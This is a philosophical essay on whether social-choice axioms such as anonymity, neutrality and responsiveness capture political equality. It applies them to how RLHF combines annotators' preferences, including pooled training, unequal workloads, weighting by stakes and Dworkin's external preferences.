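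Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) for public equality, which also requires that people be able to see that they are treated as equals. Citizens disagree about which decisions advance everyone's interests equally, and each tends to judge such questions in their own favour, but they can all recognise an equal say. In the cooperative, everyone can see that the votes count equally, but the ground-floor members can also see that the chair never calls on them.

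Niko Kolodny defends political equality as part of a wider ideal of relating to one another as equals. Flanigan (2022) explains in *Social Equality and the Stateless Society* that people who hold this ideal often begin with marriage and friendship, where it is better if neither person is the boss. Kolodny argues that in politics this ideal requires an equal opportunity to influence decisions. The cooperative fails this requirement too, because the people upstairs can persuade one another while the ground-floor members can persuade nobody.

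Flanigan, a critic of the view, quotes a concession from Kolodny's 2014 work that anarchism would in principle also establish equal relations, because nobody would make political decisions. She infers that people who share the ideal should want less government, since officials always stand above the citizens they govern. The concession also matters for voting rules, because it suggests that the ideal opposes unequal influence more directly than a lack of influence. If the cooperative chose between drainage and a terrace by tossing a coin, no member would have more say than any other.

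The cooperative comes closest to the cases James Lindley Wilson discusses in *Democratic Equality* (2019). Wilson argues that citizens owe appropriate consideration to one another's political judgments throughout the process, in discussion as well as voting. By ignoring the ground-floor members, the others deny them an equal share of authority, even if the votes are counted fairly. Appropriate consideration also need not mean identical weight at every stage, so on Wilson's account an equal vote can be objectionable and an unequal one can sometimes be acceptable.

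### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that the axioms express political equality has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Treating people as equals forbids giving one person's preference more weight than another's.
2. Anonymity states this requirement.
3. A rule that favours an option favours the people who support it, so equality also requires neutrality.
4. A person's input must count in the direction that the person intends, so equality also requires responsiveness.
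5. Therefore a rule with these properties treats people as equals.

Dahl's voting equality, Christiano's equal say and Kolodny's equal opportunity for influence all directly support the first premise. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject it when people have unequal stakes. Saunders gives the example of a decision that affects women more than men, where it might be just to give everyone some influence but women more. Dworkin would deny that equality itself forbids unequal weights. For Beitz and Wilson, whether equality forbids them depends on whether people could reasonably object to the weights or whether the weights reflect a failure to consider someone's judgment.

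Marmor tries to derive the premise from respect for people's autonomy, their ability to shape their own lives. We don't usually owe everyone equal respect, since a conscientious colleague deserves more than a lazy one. Marmor replies that the respect we owe someone depends on the role in which we regard them, and that people hold equal rights as citizens, including the right to autonomy. But this doesn't yet rule out extra votes for people with good judgment, which John Stuart Mill proposed to allocate by education. Autonomy matters most where it is more important that people choose for themselves than that they choose correctly, which isn't true of many public decisions, perhaps including those about drainage. Marmor still thinks that equal respect leads to an equal vote, but only with further assumptions.

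The second premise has a well-known source in Dasgupta and Maskin's *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (1998), which says that anonymity captures voting equality, one of Dahl's five criteria. This is right about the weight of votes, since a rule that ignores who cast which vote can't count one person's vote double. But Dahl's criterion also requires an equal opportunity to express a choice, and anonymity doesn't cover people who never received a ballot. Nor does it cover influence over other voters. If a ground-floor member and an upstairs member exchange votes, the cooperative's result stays the same, as anonymity requires. But this test holds everyone else's vote fixed, so it can't detect that the upstairs member had already persuaded ten neighbours. The example of nine voters in three counties raises the opposite worry, since the rule there violates anonymity without giving anyone a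 special role. Philosophers still disagree about whether "one person, one vote" means anonymity, equal weight, equal representation or equal voting power.

The third premise is easiest to see with a biased threshold. Suppose drainage needs 67 of the 100 votes and the terrace wins otherwise. Then 34 votes for the terrace defeat 66 for drainage, so each terrace vote offsets almost two votes for drainage. The rule is still anonymous, because it gives this advantage to anyone who supports the terrace. Someone who cares about equal opportunity for influence could deny that this treats persons unequally, since every member is free to vote for the favoured option. This answer is weak in the cooperative, where the members who need drainage can't easily come to want a terrace instead. But equal consideration of interests may call for a bias if one option protects people from serious harm, and Beitz's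 citizens might accept a bias towards drainage for the same reason.

Dasgupta and Maskin defend neutrality on different grounds. They say that in an election it prevents the procedure from discriminating against candidates, and that it excludes rules with a built-in ranking, such as a preference for the status quo. Candidates are people, and an unfair procedure can wrong them. A drainage scheme can't be wronged, so the third premise has to rely on fairness to the scheme's supporters. Dasgupta and Maskin also define neutrality more strictly than May's condition requires, because they let the collective ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda rule violates this, although it meets the weaker condition that renaming the options must rename the result in the same way. Fairness to an option's supporters may justify the weaker condition, but it gives no obvious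 reason for the stricter one.

The fourth premise depends more on democracy than on equality. A rule under which the option with fewer votes wins is anonymous and neutral, and it gives every member equal power, but everyone's vote counts against the option they chose. The rule is wrong because it disregards what people want, even though it disregards everyone's wishes equally. Saunders defines democracy as appropriate responsiveness to the members' expressed wishes, and he treats political equality as a separate requirement about how influence is distributed. Christiano's equal say and Wilson's appropriate consideration both assume some responsiveness of this kind, but Kolodny's ideal, given his concession about anarchism, doesn't clearly require it.

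Even if people's input must count in the right direction, this supports only a weak condition, that more support never harms an option. May's stronger condition, positive responsiveness, also excludes the rule that declares a tie unless one option gets two thirds of the vote, although that rule gives nobody's vote extra weight.

Dasgupta and Maskin argue for majority rule without using positive responsiveness. They assume a very large population and ask which rules avoid cycles, among those that satisfy anonymity, their strict version of neutrality, and Pareto. If any such rule avoids cycles whenever people's rankings come from a particular restricted set, majority rule does too, apart from exact ties. Every other such rule produces cycles for some set of rankings where majority rule does not. This is an argument from consistency, and it relies on equality only through the conditions that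 all the compared rules satisfy.

The premises show at most that equality requires the axioms, but the conclusion is that meeting the axioms is enough for equality. The cooperative meets all of them and still fails by the standards of Kolodny and Wilson, by Beitz's standard of acceptable terms, and by Dahl's full list of criteria. It passes only if political equality means equal weight in the count. One can repair the argument by limiting the conclusion to the decision stage, as Marmor's distinction suggests. The conclusion would then be that the cooperative counts votes as equality requires, which leaves open whether the members had a fair chance to be heard.

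The repaired argument does not lead to majority rule either. Dahl and Charles Lindblom claimed that if a minority prevails over a majority, its votes must have had greater weight. Saunders offers random ballot, which he calls lottery voting, as a counterexample. If the cooperative draws one of its 100 ballots and follows it, drainage has a 20 percent chance of winning. Even if drainage wins, each ballot had the same one in a hundred chance of being drawn. Members have equal chances of deciding the outcome, although supporters of the terrace have a better chance of getting their way. In an essay on procedural and political equality, Christiano makes the related, more general point that the criteria of procedural equality leave outcomes indeterminate.

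### How the argument entered AI alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, asked whether developers could use RLHF to align AI systems while respecting democratic norms, which he equated with treating every annotator equally. He applied Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking without cycles. Arrow proved that if such a rule satisfies Pareto and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives), there must be a dictator, one person whose strict preferences always prevail.

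Mishra notes that excluding dictators is a weak requirement, because a procedure that gave two people all the power would satisfy it. In a footnote he adds that truly democratic procedures require all annotators to have the same weight. He doesn't defend this claim, which is the first premise of the argument from equality. He concludes that no unique voting rule would allow developers to train AI systems while treating annotators equally. Arrow's theorem doesn't show this, because plurality and the Borda rule both give everyone the same weight. They violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is not a condition about how to treat people.

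Mishra's second result comes from Amartya Sen, who proved that Pareto can conflict with letting at least two people each have the final say over a private matter. Mishra illustrates this with three possible outputs about a political party. One annotator ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. The protected choices put output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3. His example contains no conflict, because neither protected choice puts another output above output 2, and the annotators don't unanimously prefer anything to it. The conflict appears if the second annotator ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3. Both annotators then prefer output 1 to output 2, so each output loses to another. Sen's theorem doesn't depend on the faulty example, and it raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks equal respect includes both Pareto and individual rights.

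Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users instead of for everyone. He assumes throughout that the annotators are representative of the users. He treats equal weight as necessary for a democratic procedure, but doesn't argue that it is enough to make a developer's decisions legitimate. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) responds to him by measuring how far a rule departs from independence and unanimity, whereas Mishra asks only whether it satisfies them. The paper also avoids calling these two conditions axioms of fairness, as is common.

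Social choice then gained a wider audience in alignment through a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 and the position paper that followed, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) expect that combining feedback in a principled way would probably make the system fairer, because it would take account of more people's input. They also expect that the feedback would generally be more accurate on questions of fact, and that more people would accept the system. They start from the whole population that an AI system affects, and suggest choosing a representative sample when developers can't ask everyone.

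Conitzer and colleagues are more cautious about the axioms. They write that anonymity captures the idea that a voting rule shouldn't favour some voters over others, and so excludes every kind of weighted voting. But they say developers might have reasons to violate it, since some evaluators have more experience or better ratings, and some have been influenced by others, so their judgments aren't independent. They leave open whether the democratic norms that apply to voting also apply to AI. The wider acceptance they expect doesn't amount to legitimacy either, because people can accept a system they have good reason to reject. The ground-floor members, for example, might accept the vote on drainage simply because they are used to losing.

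Later work has mostly used social choice theory to expose hidden choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), for example, points out that a developer who writes down principles for a model to follow still has to decide whose principles they should be. Halpern and colleagues note that a developer who treats disagreement as error also treats annotators as interchangeable. Such a developer has a reason unrelated to equality for ignoring who made each comparison, just as someone averaging ten thermometer readings ignores which thermometer gave which. An annotator who can only mark the better response is in some ways like a ground-floor member, because the comparison contains no reasons that might persuade anyone else.

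Bachmann and colleagues say they don't mean to reduce democratic governance to combining preferences. They also think that some stakeholders' preferences may deserve more weight than others', depending on the decision, and that these weights should be chosen democratically, for example by a deliberative council with expert advisers. An aggregation rule that used such unequal weights would violate anonymity, even if everyone had an equal say in choosing them.

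## Anonymity and the equal standing of persons

According to the argument from equality, a rule should be anonymous so that no person's preference gets more weight than another's. But a rule can be anonymous and give no weight to anyone's preference, and not all rules that give everybody the same role are anonymous. It also isn't obvious that equality requires equal weight when people have very unequal stakes in a decision, or when some of their preferences express contempt for others.

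### Rules that ignore everyone

Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is a meaningful requirement for AI systems, partly because a system can meet it by ignoring every stakeholder's preferences. They describe a system as a function f that takes a user's input X and the stated preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of n stakeholders. If the system ignores these preferences, then f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = f(X). Swapping two stakeholders' preferences therefore can't change the output, so the system is anonymous.

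Training can produce such a system. If the training strength β is zero, the model keeps its original probabilities, whatever the annotators preferred.

The table compares four rules for ten annotators who choose between the candid and the cautious answer. The first two ignore the annotators entirely.

| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Monotonicity | Positive responsiveness | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
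| Always candid | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always a tie | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tie unless all ten agree | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simple majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule under which the candid answer always wins violates Pareto, because that answer wins even when all ten annotators prefer the cautious one. The rule also isn't neutral, because reversing everyone's preferences doesn't reverse the result. It does meet May's positive responsiveness condition, which requires only that a tied or winning answer win after it gains support. A permanent tie is neutral but violates positive responsiveness, because it stays a tie when an answer gains support, even if everyone comes to prefer that answer. May's full set of conditions therefore excludes both rules, and the objection succeeds only against anonymity on its own.

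This defence depends on positive responsiveness. If weak monotonicity replaces it, the permanent tie meets every remaining condition except Pareto. Adding Pareto excludes the permanent tie but still admits the rule in the third row, under which the annotators' preferences produce a winner in only 2 of the 1,024 possible profiles. So responsiveness is the main condition that prevents a rule from ignoring people, although it is less closely connected to equality than anonymity is.

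Bachmann and colleagues would prefer an axiom that guarantees every stakeholder a meaningful effect on the system. They suggest participation, which requires that stating your preferences never leaves you with a worse outcome than staying silent, but only as a first step, because a system that ignores everyone also satisfies it. They also point out that most AI systems are probabilistic and can give different outputs to the same input even if they disregard stakeholders. To show that consultation made a difference, a developer would therefore have to compare how often each response appears with and without the stated preferences.

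Whether a rule is anonymous also depends on whose preferences the profile lists. A developer who follows the majority of ten annotators treats those ten alike. If the profile lists everyone the system affects, the same procedure violates anonymity, because swapping the preferences of an annotator and an outsider can change the result. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. Its ten stakeholders are the education authorities, the parents' associations and eight educational institutions, each of which wants the answers to reflect its own agenda. An anonymous count would give 80 percent of the votes to the eight institutions and none to the students, who aren't on the list.

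### Equal roles without anonymity

Anonymity does not seem necessary for equal standing. In the example of nine voters in three counties, the county rule violates anonymity, although no voter seems to have a special role. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues make this idea precise in *Equitable Voting Rules*. They call a rule equitable if, for any two voters v and w, some rearrangement of the voters puts v in w's place and leaves the result unchanged whatever the votes are. Anonymity is much stronger, because it requires that no rearrangement ever change the result.

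Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 live in the first county and voters 4, 5 and 6 in the second. Voters 1 and 2 can trade places without changing any result. Voters 1 and 4 can't always do so by themselves, but they can if their whole counties trade places. Nine voters can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, and only 1,296 of these leave every result unchanged. Those 1,296 are still enough to move any voter into any position, so the rule is equitable.

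Bartholdi and colleagues explain the difference by separating positions from the people who fill them. In their example of a hiring committee, the chair decides alone, and the committee votes only if the chair is indifferent. The chair's position differs from the others before anyone knows who will hold it. In the county rule, by contrast, all nine positions are equivalent. A voter has no reason to prefer one position to another, but may care a great deal about who else is in the same county, which would not matter under an anonymous rule.

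If everyone votes independently and at random with the same probabilities, equal positions also give all voters the same chance of casting the deciding vote. The reverse doesn't hold. Bartholdi and colleagues cite a follow-up by Bhatnagar that found rules that give voters this equal chance but aren't equitable. Random ballot also gives equal chances, but after the draw one person has a position that nobody else shares. Under the county rule, the positions remain equivalent after people have taken them.

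This kind of equality allows a minority to win. If the nine voters split five to four, the four can be distributed in 126 ways. They win in 27 of these, or about 21 percent, by having two members in each of two counties. In larger populations the winning group can be a much smaller fraction. For example, a university might have 100 staff in ten departments of ten, with one member of every department on each of ten committees. If all the members of some department and some committee agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. The department and committee share one member, so 19 people can defeat 81. Bartholdi and colleagues show that this rule is equitable, neutral and positively responsive, so it meets all of May's conditions except anonymity.

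They also prove that a group that can always win under an equitable rule must have at least √n members, where n is the number of voters. As a special case, suppose 100 voters sit in a circle, moving everyone the same number of places never changes a result, and some group of nine wins whenever its members agree. If we move this group k places around the circle, we get another group that always wins. The two groups must share a member, since otherwise they could support different options and both win. They share a member only if two people in the original group sit k places apart, or if k is zero. Nine people form only 81 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves, and each pair covers only one of the 100 possible rotations, so the group needs at least ten people.

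For every population size n, Bartholdi and colleagues construct an equitable rule that meets May's other conditions and lets a group of about 2√n voters decide the outcome if they all vote the same way. They argue that even √n people can be hard to coordinate, since √n is almost 12,000 in an electorate of 140 million. But that is less than one voter in ten thousand, and it is hard to believe that their agreement should override everyone else's votes.

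The rule for the 100 staff treats everyone equally as long as nobody assigns them to departments and committees with the vote in mind. Someone who knew their preferences in advance could make an option win by putting 19 of its supporters in the right places. Bartholdi and colleagues regard vulnerability to manipulation as a separate question from equity. That is reasonable if equality concerns only the voters' positions, but someone who can choose the winner by assigning people to groups has more power than any voter. Anonymity removes this power because the result no longer depends on who is in which group. This is especially valuable when a developer can both see annotators' preferences and decide how to group them.

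The requirement of equal roles can be extended from individuals to pairs, so that any two voters must be able to take the places of any other two without changing a result. The county rule fails this test, because two people from the same county can't take the places of two people from different counties. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that, for almost every population size, simple majority is the only neutral and positively responsive rule that passes. (The proportion of exceptions among the numbers up to N approaches zero as N grows.) If the requirement extends to groups of six, there are no exceptions. So a defender of majority rule can assume much less than full anonymity, but must assume that equality applies to groups as well as individuals.

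### Anonymous rules applied to groups

A developer might group annotators by language or country, combine the preferences within each group and then combine the group results. Each step can be anonymous even though the final result depends on who is in which group. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, asks whether any reasonable rule avoids this.

The condition he uses comes from the economist Chris Chambers. It compares applying a rule directly to everyone's preferences with applying it in two stages. The first stage applies the rule within each group and replaces every member's preference with the group's result. The second applies the same rule to everyone, using these new preferences. The two outcomes must match for every way of dividing people into groups. Majority rule fails this condition in the example of the nine voters. If four people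 support x, y wins a direct vote. But if two counties choose x, all six of their residents count as supporters of x, which wins six to three.

Mori proves that, with at least four options, no ranking rule satisfies this condition together with anonymity, neutrality and Pareto. His proof assumes an infinite population from which any finite group can be drawn. With two options, exactly one rule satisfies all four conditions. It is the rule in the third row of the table, which declares a tie unless everyone strictly prefers the same option, so preferences almost never decide the outcome.

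A rule can easily be immune to gerrymandering if it abandons anonymity. Suppose there is a fixed order of seniority, and the most senior person in any group decides for it. The grouping then makes no difference, because the most senior person of all decides for their own group and again when the groups' decisions are combined. This rule is a dictatorship, so immunity to gerrymandering isn't by itself a sign of equality.

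The theorem doesn't affect a developer who counts all annotators in one step, since there are no groups to manipulate. It also doesn't rule out averaging ratings. If three people rate an answer 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5. If the first two form a group, replacing each of their ratings with the group's average of 3 still gives 5. But averaging makes sense only if a 9 from one person means the same as a 9 from another, and Mori doesn't assume that preferences are comparable between people in this way. He finds that the impossibility remains even with information about how people rank lotteries over the options, and that it then begins at three options.

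### Unequal stakes

Equal weight can also seem unfair when a decision matters far more to some people than to others. Suppose users often ask a chatbot whether skipping meals is a good way to lose weight. One answer gives tips immediately, and the other begins with a warning that skipping meals can be dangerous for people who take insulin. Of 100 users, 90 don't take insulin and find the warning slightly annoying. The other ten do, and could end up in hospital without the warning. If every preference has equal weight, the answer without the warning wins by 90 to 10.

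In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power should be proportional to stakes. They define a person's stake as how much the choice between the options matters to their interests, so strong feelings alone don't give anyone more power. If each insulin user has 20 times as much at stake as each of the others, the warning wins under this rule by 200 to 90.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey claim that their proposal follows from equal respect, which people usually cite in support of equal votes. Equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, as in most general elections. But when stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with almost nothing to lose outvote the insulin users. They also appeal to autonomy. When a decision concerns only one person, that person should make it alone, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the same reasoning supports a larger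 say for anyone with more at stake. They reject Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because knowing more about a subject doesn't give someone a right to represent other people's interests. A doctor among the 90 could try to persuade the others but would get no extra weight.

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) shows how this can matter across several decisions. Three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal is enormously important to one person, who supports it, and slightly unwelcome to the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, so everyone loses the vote they care about most. If votes are weighted by how much each proposal affects the voter, all three can pass.

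Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a simple theorem about such weights. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let g be a function that can give extra importance to the interests of people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, person i has the weight

|g(Iᵢ(x)) − g(Iᵢ(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, x defeats y exactly when the sum of g(Iᵢ(x)) over all people is larger than the sum of g(Iᵢ(y)). This is because the total weight behind x is what its supporters would gain if x were chosen over y, and the total weight behind y is what x's opponents would lose. Each option has a single total, so the results can't form a cycle, as they can under ordinary majority rule. The weights depend on the pair of options. For example, if two answers contain the same warning in different words, the insulin users have little at stake in the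 choice and should have little extra weight.

This method violates anonymity. Suppose three insulin users exchange preferences with three other people. Ten people still prefer the warning, but it now loses by 147 to 143. Bachmann and colleagues give this kind of case as another reason to doubt anonymity, which would forbid extra consideration for the stakeholders a system affects most. However, the violation arises only because people exchanged preferences and kept their stakes. If each report includes both a preference and a stake, exchanging whole reports leaves the result at 200 to 90. The outcome then doesn't depend on who submits which report, just as under majority rule, so the dispute is about what reports should include.

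Someone then has to measure the stakes, and the result may depend on that person's judgment. If each insulin user's stake were 8 instead of 20, the warning would lose by 90 to 80. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that comparing people's interests requires a theory of justice, which can also give priority to those who are worst off. Angell and Huseby support proportional weights but object to setting them this way. They argue that people disagree about justice, and that citizens lose the chance to decide the question together if the weights are already based on one theory.

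Angell and Huseby also claim that, on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, two equally well-off people have equal stakes even if a decision affects one of them hugely and the other hardly at all. This doesn't follow from the formula, which measures the difference the decision makes to each person. Their objection about disagreement is stronger, but a similar objection applies to their own proposal. They would weigh how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how important those interests are to that person and how large the effect is, and people can disagree about all three.

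Angell and Huseby concede that an official body might find it very hard to collect the data needed to set the weights, and that doing so might intrude too much on people's privacy. In the example, the developer would have to find out who takes insulin and decide how many small annoyances equal one trip to hospital. If the developer relied on people's own estimates, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that voting sincerely is the best strategy once the weights are fixed, but this doesn't make people honest while the weights are still being set.

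Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should still vote when their stakes are already known, because knowing how much a decision matters to someone doesn't tell us which option they prefer. Insulin users, for example, may already know the danger and find the warning patronising. A developer who assumed otherwise and added the warning without asking would be deciding for them. This is a good reason to ask them, but it doesn't settle how much their answers should count.

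### Preferences about other people

Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguished personal preferences from external ones. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises personal preferences as those about what the person holding them does or gets, and external preferences as those about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that when a society distributes goods and opportunities, the right to equal concern and respect requires it to count only the personal ones.

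Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to prepare for their religion's month of fasting. One answer gives detailed help, and the other tells them to look elsewhere. Three of ten annotators belong to the religion and want the detailed answer. The other seven would never ask the question, but they prefer the unhelpful answer because they dislike the religion and want fewer people to practise it. Majority rule selects the unhelpful answer, seven to three. If only personal preferences count, the seven count as indifferent and the detailed answer wins, three to zero.

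Dworkin objects to the first result because believers' chances of getting help depend on what other people think of their way of life. It is normal for someone's preferences to fail because of competition for scarce resources, but unfair for them to fail because of contempt. *Taking Rights Seriously* applies this reasoning to Heman Sweatt, a Black applicant whom the University of Texas law school rejected in the 1940s. *Affirmative Action in Higher Education* explains that Dworkin's analysis relied partly on the claim that preferences for such discrimination are illegitimate.

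Dworkin also called counting external preferences double counting. If non-believers want the detailed answer for the believers' sake, each believer benefits from their own preference and from someone else's concern for them. This charge is weaker when people vote than when a government adds up their satisfactions, because each annotator marks only one response and nobody's mark counts twice. The complaint about contempt is the better argument because it doesn't depend on double counting.

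Critics can reply that ignoring external preferences itself treats people unequally. In the fasting example, three annotators affect the result and seven don't. Under Dworkin's filter, two people who mark the same response might be counted differently because of their reasons, so a rule that uses only the marks can't both apply the filter and remain anonymous. Many external preferences are also sincere moral convictions, and people may reasonably feel insulted if a developer discards theirs.

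The filter can also exclude generous preferences. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the lawyer Michael Winger objected that arguments for welfare programmes and charity must also depend on external preferences. Among ten customers of the college-admissions chatbot, two might need the grant for poor students and want the chatbot to mention it, while five find the information inconvenient. The other three don't need the grant but want it mentioned for the sake of those who do. The vote is tied at five to five if all preferences count, but the students who need the grant lose by five to two if only personal preferences count.

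According to EBSCO, Dworkin thought that the principle of equality doesn't always require equal treatment. He could therefore accept that the filter treats preferences differently and still maintain that it respects everyone. This is a plausible defence of ignoring contempt, since nobody needs the power to hold others down to be an equal, but a much less plausible defence of ignoring generosity. If the filter removes only contempt, however, someone has to judge which preferences express it, and the comparisons don't show this.

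Dworkin doubted that a political process could separate personal from external preferences, and he saw individual rights as protection against decisions that external preferences would probably determine. A developer could similarly decide in advance that the chatbot may not refuse ordinary help because of someone's religion. This rule would violate neutrality, because the unhelpful answer couldn't win however many annotators preferred it, but it wouldn't require anyone to examine the annotators' motives or reduce the weight of their marks.

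## Equal annotators or equal comparisons

In the examples so far, majority rule counted each annotator once. Pooled training, which fits one reward model to all comparisons without regard to who made them, counts each comparison once. The two methods agree when every annotator supplies the same number of comparisons. Otherwise, pooled training gives more weight to annotators who supply more comparisons.

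### When two annotators outweigh eight

Suppose ten annotators judge answers to many business plans, and every comparison is between a candid answer and a cautious one. Two annotators always prefer the candid answer and supply 500 comparisons each, while the other eight always prefer the cautious answer and supply 50 each. Then 1,000 of the 1,400 comparisons, or 71 percent, favour candour, although only 20 percent of the annotators do.

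Suppose the reward model fits only one number, d, the reward for candid answers minus the reward for cautious ones. Pooled training gives d = ln(1000/400), or about +0.92, which pushes the chatbot towards candour. Counting each person once gives d = ln(2/8), or about −1.39, which would push it towards caution.

Each term in the standard training loss, as Halpern and colleagues write it, contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the annotator. Reassigning comparisons from one annotator to another therefore leaves the reward unchanged. Such data are anonymous in the everyday sense, but the axiom of anonymity requires more. The reward must also stay the same when two people swap preferences and each keeps their own workload.

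If one of the two heavy labellers swaps views with one of the eight light ones, two of the ten annotators still prefer candour, but they now supply only 550 comparisons. Candour's lead falls to ln(550/850), or about −0.44, and caution wins. So anonymity over persons fails, even though the developer gave every record the same weight.

When the original two heavy labellers agree, they always decide the outcome, whatever the other eight prefer. This violates even the weaker idea of equal roles that Bartholdi and colleagues proposed, because under an equitable rule for ten people, a group that always decides the outcome when its members agree must have at least four members. Pooled training is still neutral and positively responsive in this example, like the rule that gave one person three votes.

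One could formally restore anonymity by treating workload as part of each annotator's report, just as weighted votes satisfy anonymity when stakes are exchanged along with preferences. But a high stake is at least a reason to give someone more weight, whereas workload mostly reflects how much time people had, how fast they work and how many tasks the developer gave them. Weighting by workload makes sense if all annotators are trying to perceive the same fact and their errors are independent, because 500 comparisons then contain ten times as much information as 50. But if an annotator has a settled view about candour, the 500th comparison mostly repeats the information in the first.

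These workloads are hypothetical, but a developer who stores an annotator code with each comparison can easily measure how uneven the real ones are. One measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the annotators' shares of the comparisons. It equals 10 for ten annotators with equal shares and about 3.8 in the example. Without the codes, nobody can tell whether a majority of the comparisons comes from a majority of the annotators.

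### Pooled training as a lottery among labellers

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe each annotator's power more exactly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, pooled training gives each person the same expected welfare as they would get from a lottery. For each query, which is a choice between two responses to a prompt, the lottery draws one annotator who labelled it and follows their choice. Each annotator's chance of being drawn is proportional to the number of comparisons they supplied on that query.

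The proof needs a little notation. Each response has a list of features, such as its length or how candid it is, and person n's utility is a weighted sum of these features, with weights θₙ. For a query z, let α_z be the first response's features minus the second's, and let μ_z be the share of comparisons on z that favour the first response. A model with weights θ chooses the first response with probability σ(α_z · θ), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. At the best-fitting weights θ̂,

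average of μ_z α_z = average of σ(α_z · θ̂) α_z,

where both averages run over all queries. Multiplying both sides by θₙ turns them into utilities. The left side is then what person n gains on average from the lottery, compared with always getting the second response, and the right side is what n gains from the trained model. The two are equal for every person, including people who labelled nothing.

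In the example, the trained model gives candid answers 71 percent of the time, the same rate as the lottery. Each heavy labeller has a 36 percent chance of deciding a query, and each light labeller has less than a 4 percent chance. Saunders defended lottery voting because it gives each person an equal chance of deciding, but this lottery gives an equal chance to each comparison instead.

The result depends on several assumptions.

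- People's utilities must be linear in a fixed set of features, and the reward model must use the same features.
- Training and deployment must involve the same mix of queries.
- The fit must reach its optimum without a penalty on large weights, which would shift the result.
- The deployed model must choose between responses with the fitted probabilities.

In the two-answer case with equal starting probabilities, the last assumption corresponds to a training strength of β = 1. With β = 5, the model would give the candid answer 99 percent of the time, whereas the lottery would select one of the eight cautious annotators on 29 percent of queries. Stronger training therefore removes most of the influence that the theorem gives those annotators.

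The equivalence also concerns averages over queries, and annotators who supply equal totals can still have unequal influence on each topic. Suppose ten annotators supply 100 comparisons each, split evenly overall between business plans and poems, and seven of them prefer candour on both. If those seven supply most of the comparisons on business plans, candour might get 450 of the 500 there and 250 of the 500 on poems. A reward model with one number for candour fits the overall share, 70 percent, to both topics, whereas the lottery would give 90 percent on plans and 50 percent on poems. Someone who values candour equally on both topics does equally well either way, but someone who cares only about business plans does not. The theorem doesn't apply to the second person because their utility isn't linear in the single feature.

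A reward model that can distinguish plans from poems would learn 90 percent for plans and 50 percent for poems, although the seven are 70 percent of the annotators. To give people equal weight, a developer therefore has to equalise their shares of the comparisons within each kind of query.

In the limiting case where annotators always mark the response they prefer, and each annotator's share of the comparisons is the same on every query, the lottery becomes a random ballot weighted by labelling share. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can then gain by misreporting. When annotators choose less consistently, they can gain by exaggerating. Suppose an annotator values candour one unit more than caution and honestly marks it 73 percent of the time. If this annotator supplies 500 of the 1,400 comparisons, marking candour every time raises its overall share by almost 10 percentage points.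 An annotator with 50 comparisons can raise it by only about 1 point, so heavy labellers also have the most to gain from exaggerating.

### What the comparisons leave out

The annotator's identity is one example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. The instructions an annotator followed or the day of the week can also affect a judgment, even though the reward model doesn't receive them as input. Training has to average over all of these factors, and the resulting reward model depends on what it averages.

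In the college-admissions example, suppose 80 percent of the customers are well off, and information about the grant is worth 10 units to each poor student but is a 1-unit annoyance to everyone else. The average value of mentioning the grant is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, but 80 percent of the comparisons go against it. Comparisons don't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people rated the responses numerically instead, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the average. If the well-off customers also answer more questions each, their share of the comparisons rises above 80 percent.

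As a partial remedy, they propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, so that developers can recognise disagreement from a wide spread. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without knowing which annotators had followed which instructions. This is useful, but the spread still measures variation across comparisons, not annotators. In the example with 1,400 comparisons, it could reveal the disagreement about candour but not that eight of the ten annotators are on the side with fewer comparisons.

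A developer could avoid unequal workloads by asking each annotator for only one comparison. Everyone would then have equal weight, but the developer could not tell indifference from disagreement. Suppose nobody in one population cares whether answers are candid or cautious, and everyone marks one at random. In another, half the people strongly prefer candour and half strongly prefer caution. With one comparison per person, both populations produce a 50–50 split.

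If each person makes two comparisons of similar business plans, their two marks agree about half the time in the indifferent population and almost always in the divided one. To tell the populations apart, the developer needs to know only which marks came from the same person, and a code for each person is enough for that. The test assumes that the marks are independent once we know the person's view. If indifferent annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, they look like people with strong views.

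Halpern and colleagues extend this reasoning to models in which utilities are linear in known features. They report that one comparison per annotator can't show which of two responses is better by a standard that favours equal outcomes, but that two can reveal the whole distribution of preference types under what they call mild structural conditions.

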